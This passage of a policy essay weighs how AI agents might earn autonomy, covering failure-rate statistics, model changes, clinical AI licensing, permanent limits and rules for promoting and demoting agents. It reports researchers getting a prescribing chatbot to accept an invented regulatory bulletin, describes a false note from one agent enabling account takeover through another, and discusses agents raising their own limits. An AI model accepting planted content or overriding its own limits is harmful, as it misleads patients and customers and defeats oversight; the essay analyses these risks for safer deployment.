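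Supporters of earned authority can reply that a company can stage rare cases instead of waiting for them to occur. Suppose testers play 3,000 patients who have signs of bleeding, and the agent refuses every renewal. Its failure rate on such requests is then probably below 0.1%. If one real request in 100 comes from a patient with signs of bleeding, at most one request in 100,000 would lead to a wrong renewal of this kind. Establishing the same limit from ordinary requests would take 300,000 of them.

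This is a good reply only for dangers that someone has thought of, and only if the staged patients resemble real ones. Rabanser and colleagues note that US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Nobody could collect the three billion hours of clean record needed to demonstrate that, so engineers also analyse the design and add backup systems. A business can do something similar, because a cap or a missing permission limits the damage from an error even if the agent has no record.

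### Model changes, manipulation and scope creep

A company may change the model behind its agent several times a year, and each new model starts with no record in that job. The new model will often be better. Rabanser and colleagues found that the most recent models broke far fewer rules in a customer service test. But they also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, so an upgrade can improve average performance and still break something that used to work.

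A good record with honest customers doesn't show how an agent will respond once people learn to exploit it. The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026) reports that in January, researchers at the security firm Mindgard gave Doctronic's chatbot an invented regulatory bulletin, which it accepted as genuine. Ordinary patients are unlikely to try this, so even thousands of successful prescription renewals might not reveal the weakness.

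The setting can also change without anyone altering the agent. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that a company should judge an agent's autonomy partly by what other agents could do under its influence. Suppose a service agent can only add notes to customers' files. The company later introduces a second agent that reads those notes before deciding whether to change a customer's address. The first agent's permissions have not changed, but a false note can now help a thief take over an account. Parisel's method is deliberately cautious and flags possible influence even if it never occurs.

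Mello warns of scope creep in a *JAMA Health Forum* commentary reported by TechTarget. After a company adopts a tool, vendors may be able to alter it significantly with less scrutiny than it received at the start. The agent's task can also widen. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that they hope to add new prescriptions in low-risk situations, such as antibiotics, if the system proves safe. A good record of renewals would be weak evidence that the agent could do this safely, because starting an antibiotic requires deciding whether the patient has a bacterial infection, and renewals don't involve that decision.

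A company can answer these objections by controlling the changes itself. It can keep using one version of the model, list the permitted tasks and start a new record after any change. Vendors eventually withdraw old models, so this only postpones the problem, but it gives the company time to test the replacement.

### Licensing clinical AI

Medicine already grants authority to people step by step, through licensing. In the *Health Affairs* article *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) argues for licensing clinical AI too. Regulators of medical devices usually assess narrow products, such as software that reads one type of scan, whereas a generative model may interpret test results, adjust doses and counsel patients. Bressman thinks this range of tasks makes the model more like a practitioner than a device.

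Bressman compares Utah's approach with American medicine before the Flexner Report of 1910, which exposed large differences between medical schools and led to common standards. He worries that companies will choose their own benchmarks, persuade a regulator to accept them and study performance only after launch. He wants national standards and a central authority to apply them. Passing a medical exam wouldn't be enough, because models that do well on exams can still invent facts, agree too readily with patients or give unpredictable answers in practice.

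The licensing idea comes from *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025). As CHLPI, a health law centre at Harvard, describes it, a developer would obtain a licence for its base model that defines the model's scope of practice. The model would have to meet minimum standards, complete a period of supervised practice and take regular tests afterwards. According to Penn LDI, a health economics institute, three other health policy researchers, Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter, have endorsed licensing, particularly for systems that carry out tasks without supervision.

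Licensing guards well against scope creep, because a system licensed to renew prescriptions couldn't start new ones without further assessment. It works less well when the product changes. Penn LDI notes that one company may build a model, another may adapt it and a third may add tools. A licence for the base model would leave much of the finished product untested. A doctor with a dangerous habit harms only her own patients, but a licensed model could repeat the same mistake in every clinic that uses it, so it should have to meet a higher standard than a doctor for errors of that kind.

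A licensing law could also make authority easier to gain than to lose. Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from a US policy group, has three classes of licence and four levels of autonomy. Applicants would get a final decision within 90 days, but the licensing board would need a two-thirds majority to pass any rule restricting what AI may do. A minority of the board could therefore block a general restriction even if early results were bad.

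### The case for permanent limits

Some critics think agents should never be given certain kinds of autonomy, however good their record. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known statement of this view. It defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond the constraints people have set. An agent that chooses among tools supplied by its developers ranks lower on the paper's scale, even if it works through many steps alone.

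Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk grows with the control people give up. As long as developers decide which functions exist, they can block dangerous ones, such as contacting outsiders. An agent that can write new functions may find a way around any such block. They examined the effects of autonomy on values including privacy, safety and security, and found many foreseeable harms from full autonomy and no clear benefit. They also describe a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

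Most business agents fall below this threshold. The lamp shop's agent can only call the tools it has, and a coding agent in a sealed workspace writes its own code but can't exceed the workspace's limits. The argument is strongest against letting an agent change its own limits. An agent that can raise its refund cap or edit the list of approved drugs can make any other restriction meaningless, and the company has little to gain from allowing such changes. The missile example supports the narrower conclusion that someone needs independent evidence before an irreversible act.

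There is also a practical argument for permanently limiting some other actions. In the earlier database example, one destructive error in 100,000 tasks would cost a company an average of $10 per task. To show that an agent makes such errors no more often than that, the company would need 300,000 tasks without one. At 1,000 tasks a month, this would take 25 years, and the company would replace the model many times before then. In practice, the agent's live record can never be long enough to earn it the right to delete the only copy of a database.

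Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects to staged pilots in general because they replace continuous physician review with occasional review. Occasional review may be enough for acne cream, but the objection is much stronger for blood thinners, since a physician who checks one renewal in ten a month later can't prevent a bleed. The pharmacy editorial *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone* goes further. It accepts supervised use in selected areas but finds that current evidence doesn't justify letting AI make any independent decisions about medicines.

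### Delay and human error

Permanent limits also have drawbacks, because the people who keep the authority make mistakes too. In the Kenyan clinics, clinicians working without AI made a diagnostic error in roughly a third of visits. Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, recommends that regulators stop requiring a clinician's involvement when an AI system meets three criteria, including being at least as accurate as the average clinician on the same task.

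It would be unreasonable to accept a 2% error rate on refunds from clerks but no errors from an agent. But few companies have measured their clerks' error rate. A shop can measure it by having a reviewer check a mix of refunds decided by clerks and by the agent, without telling her which are which. Where mistakes could cause serious harm, matching the clerks' average isn't enough to justify more authority, because fifty clerks tend to make different mistakes, while one agent may repeat the same mistake with every customer until someone notices.

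Waiting for approval can be dangerous too. Suppose that physician review causes 2% of patients on a blood thinner to run out of tablets, and that one in 200 of those patients has a stroke as a result. Review then harms one patient in 10,000. If it prevents fewer serious errors than that, patients would be safer without it. But the clinic could instead let the agent issue a week's supply to patients who report no new symptoms while a physician considers the full renewal. Delay is a good reason to give an agent some authority, but often much less than it would need to replace the physician.

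### Growth in capability and evidence of reliability

Rapid progress is another reason to doubt permanent limits. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures capability by a "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. In its original results, this horizon doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated those results in November with much longer tasks and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A company that set its limits two years ago may now be giving people work that an agent does better.

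The finding is good evidence about what agents can do, but a 50% success rate is a poor basis for letting one act alone. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes that METR's earlier results showed much shorter horizons at an 80% success rate, and that very few of those earlier tasks penalised mistakes. Progress has been less impressive where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

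Reliability has improved more slowly. Rabanser and colleagues combined measures of consistency, resistance to disruption and the accuracy of agents' confidence into one score. Across models released over 24 months, the score rose moderately in customer service tasks and hardly at all in a test of general assistants. The newest models they tested are from mid-2026, so current ones may do better.

They measured rule-breaking separately from that score, because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. The most capable models did best on this measure, which matters most for limits on authority. Serious violations were rare, and the most common were wrong charges and refunds. But the test had only 26 tasks, each run five times, for a total of 130 runs per model. Even if a model had no serious violations, the upper bound on its violation rate would be about 2.3%, and higher in reality because repeated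 runs of one task aren't independent. Such a test can show that models are improving, but not that a model is safe enough to renew prescriptions for blood thinners on its own.

### A promotion rule

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies set minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot into production. A workable rule also has to specify what counts as an event, how many cases the agent needs and what happens after a failure. The company should write the rule down before it sees any results. Utah and Doctronic adjusted the scope of their data collection by agreement during their pilot, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. They had sensible reasons for starting with safety data, but a company that can revise its pass mark during a pilot will be tempted to choose one that its agent has already met.

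Failures must stay in an agent's record. Suppose a shop gives its agent more authority after 250 correct refunds in a row and restarts the count after each error. An agent that gets 1.2% of refunds wrong would take about 1,600 refunds on average to produce such a run by luck. Keeping the failure in the count and requiring more cases is better. With one failure in n cases, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, so an agent that needed 3,000 cases without a failure to show a rate below 0.1% needs about 4,700 in total after one failure.

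OpenAI's uneven success rates suggest that each kind of action needs its own threshold. A good record with refunds up to £100 might justify a limit of £150, but not permission to change customers' addresses. The company should also ask what it would gain from the extra authority. If the agent never needs to delete backups, the company shouldn't let it, however good its record.

An agent should return to its earlier level of supervision when its model changes, or when there is a major change in its tools, instructions or customers. The company can shorten the new trial by letting the new model propose actions on live cases while the old one continues to act, then comparing the two. Replaying old conversations takes less effort but is less informative, because the new model may ask questions that the recorded customer never answered.

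The rule also needs a trigger for withdrawing authority. One serious bleed linked to a wrong apixaban renewal should be enough to restore advance review. For refunds, the shop might check 200 a month and tolerate an error rate of 1%. If it restores prior approval whenever it finds six or more errors, an agent with a 1% error rate will lose its authority by chance in fewer than 2% of months. If the true error rate rises to 5%, the shop has about a 93% chance of restoring approval after the first month, assuming that the reviewer recognises every error. The payment system should make this change automatically, so that nobody has to argue for it while the agent is saving the company money.

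Demotion also requires people who can take over the work. A shop that dismisses its refund team after promoting the agent may not be able to afford to restore human approval when errors begin. It should keep enough trained staff to handle the requests and give them some real cases every week so they stay in practice.
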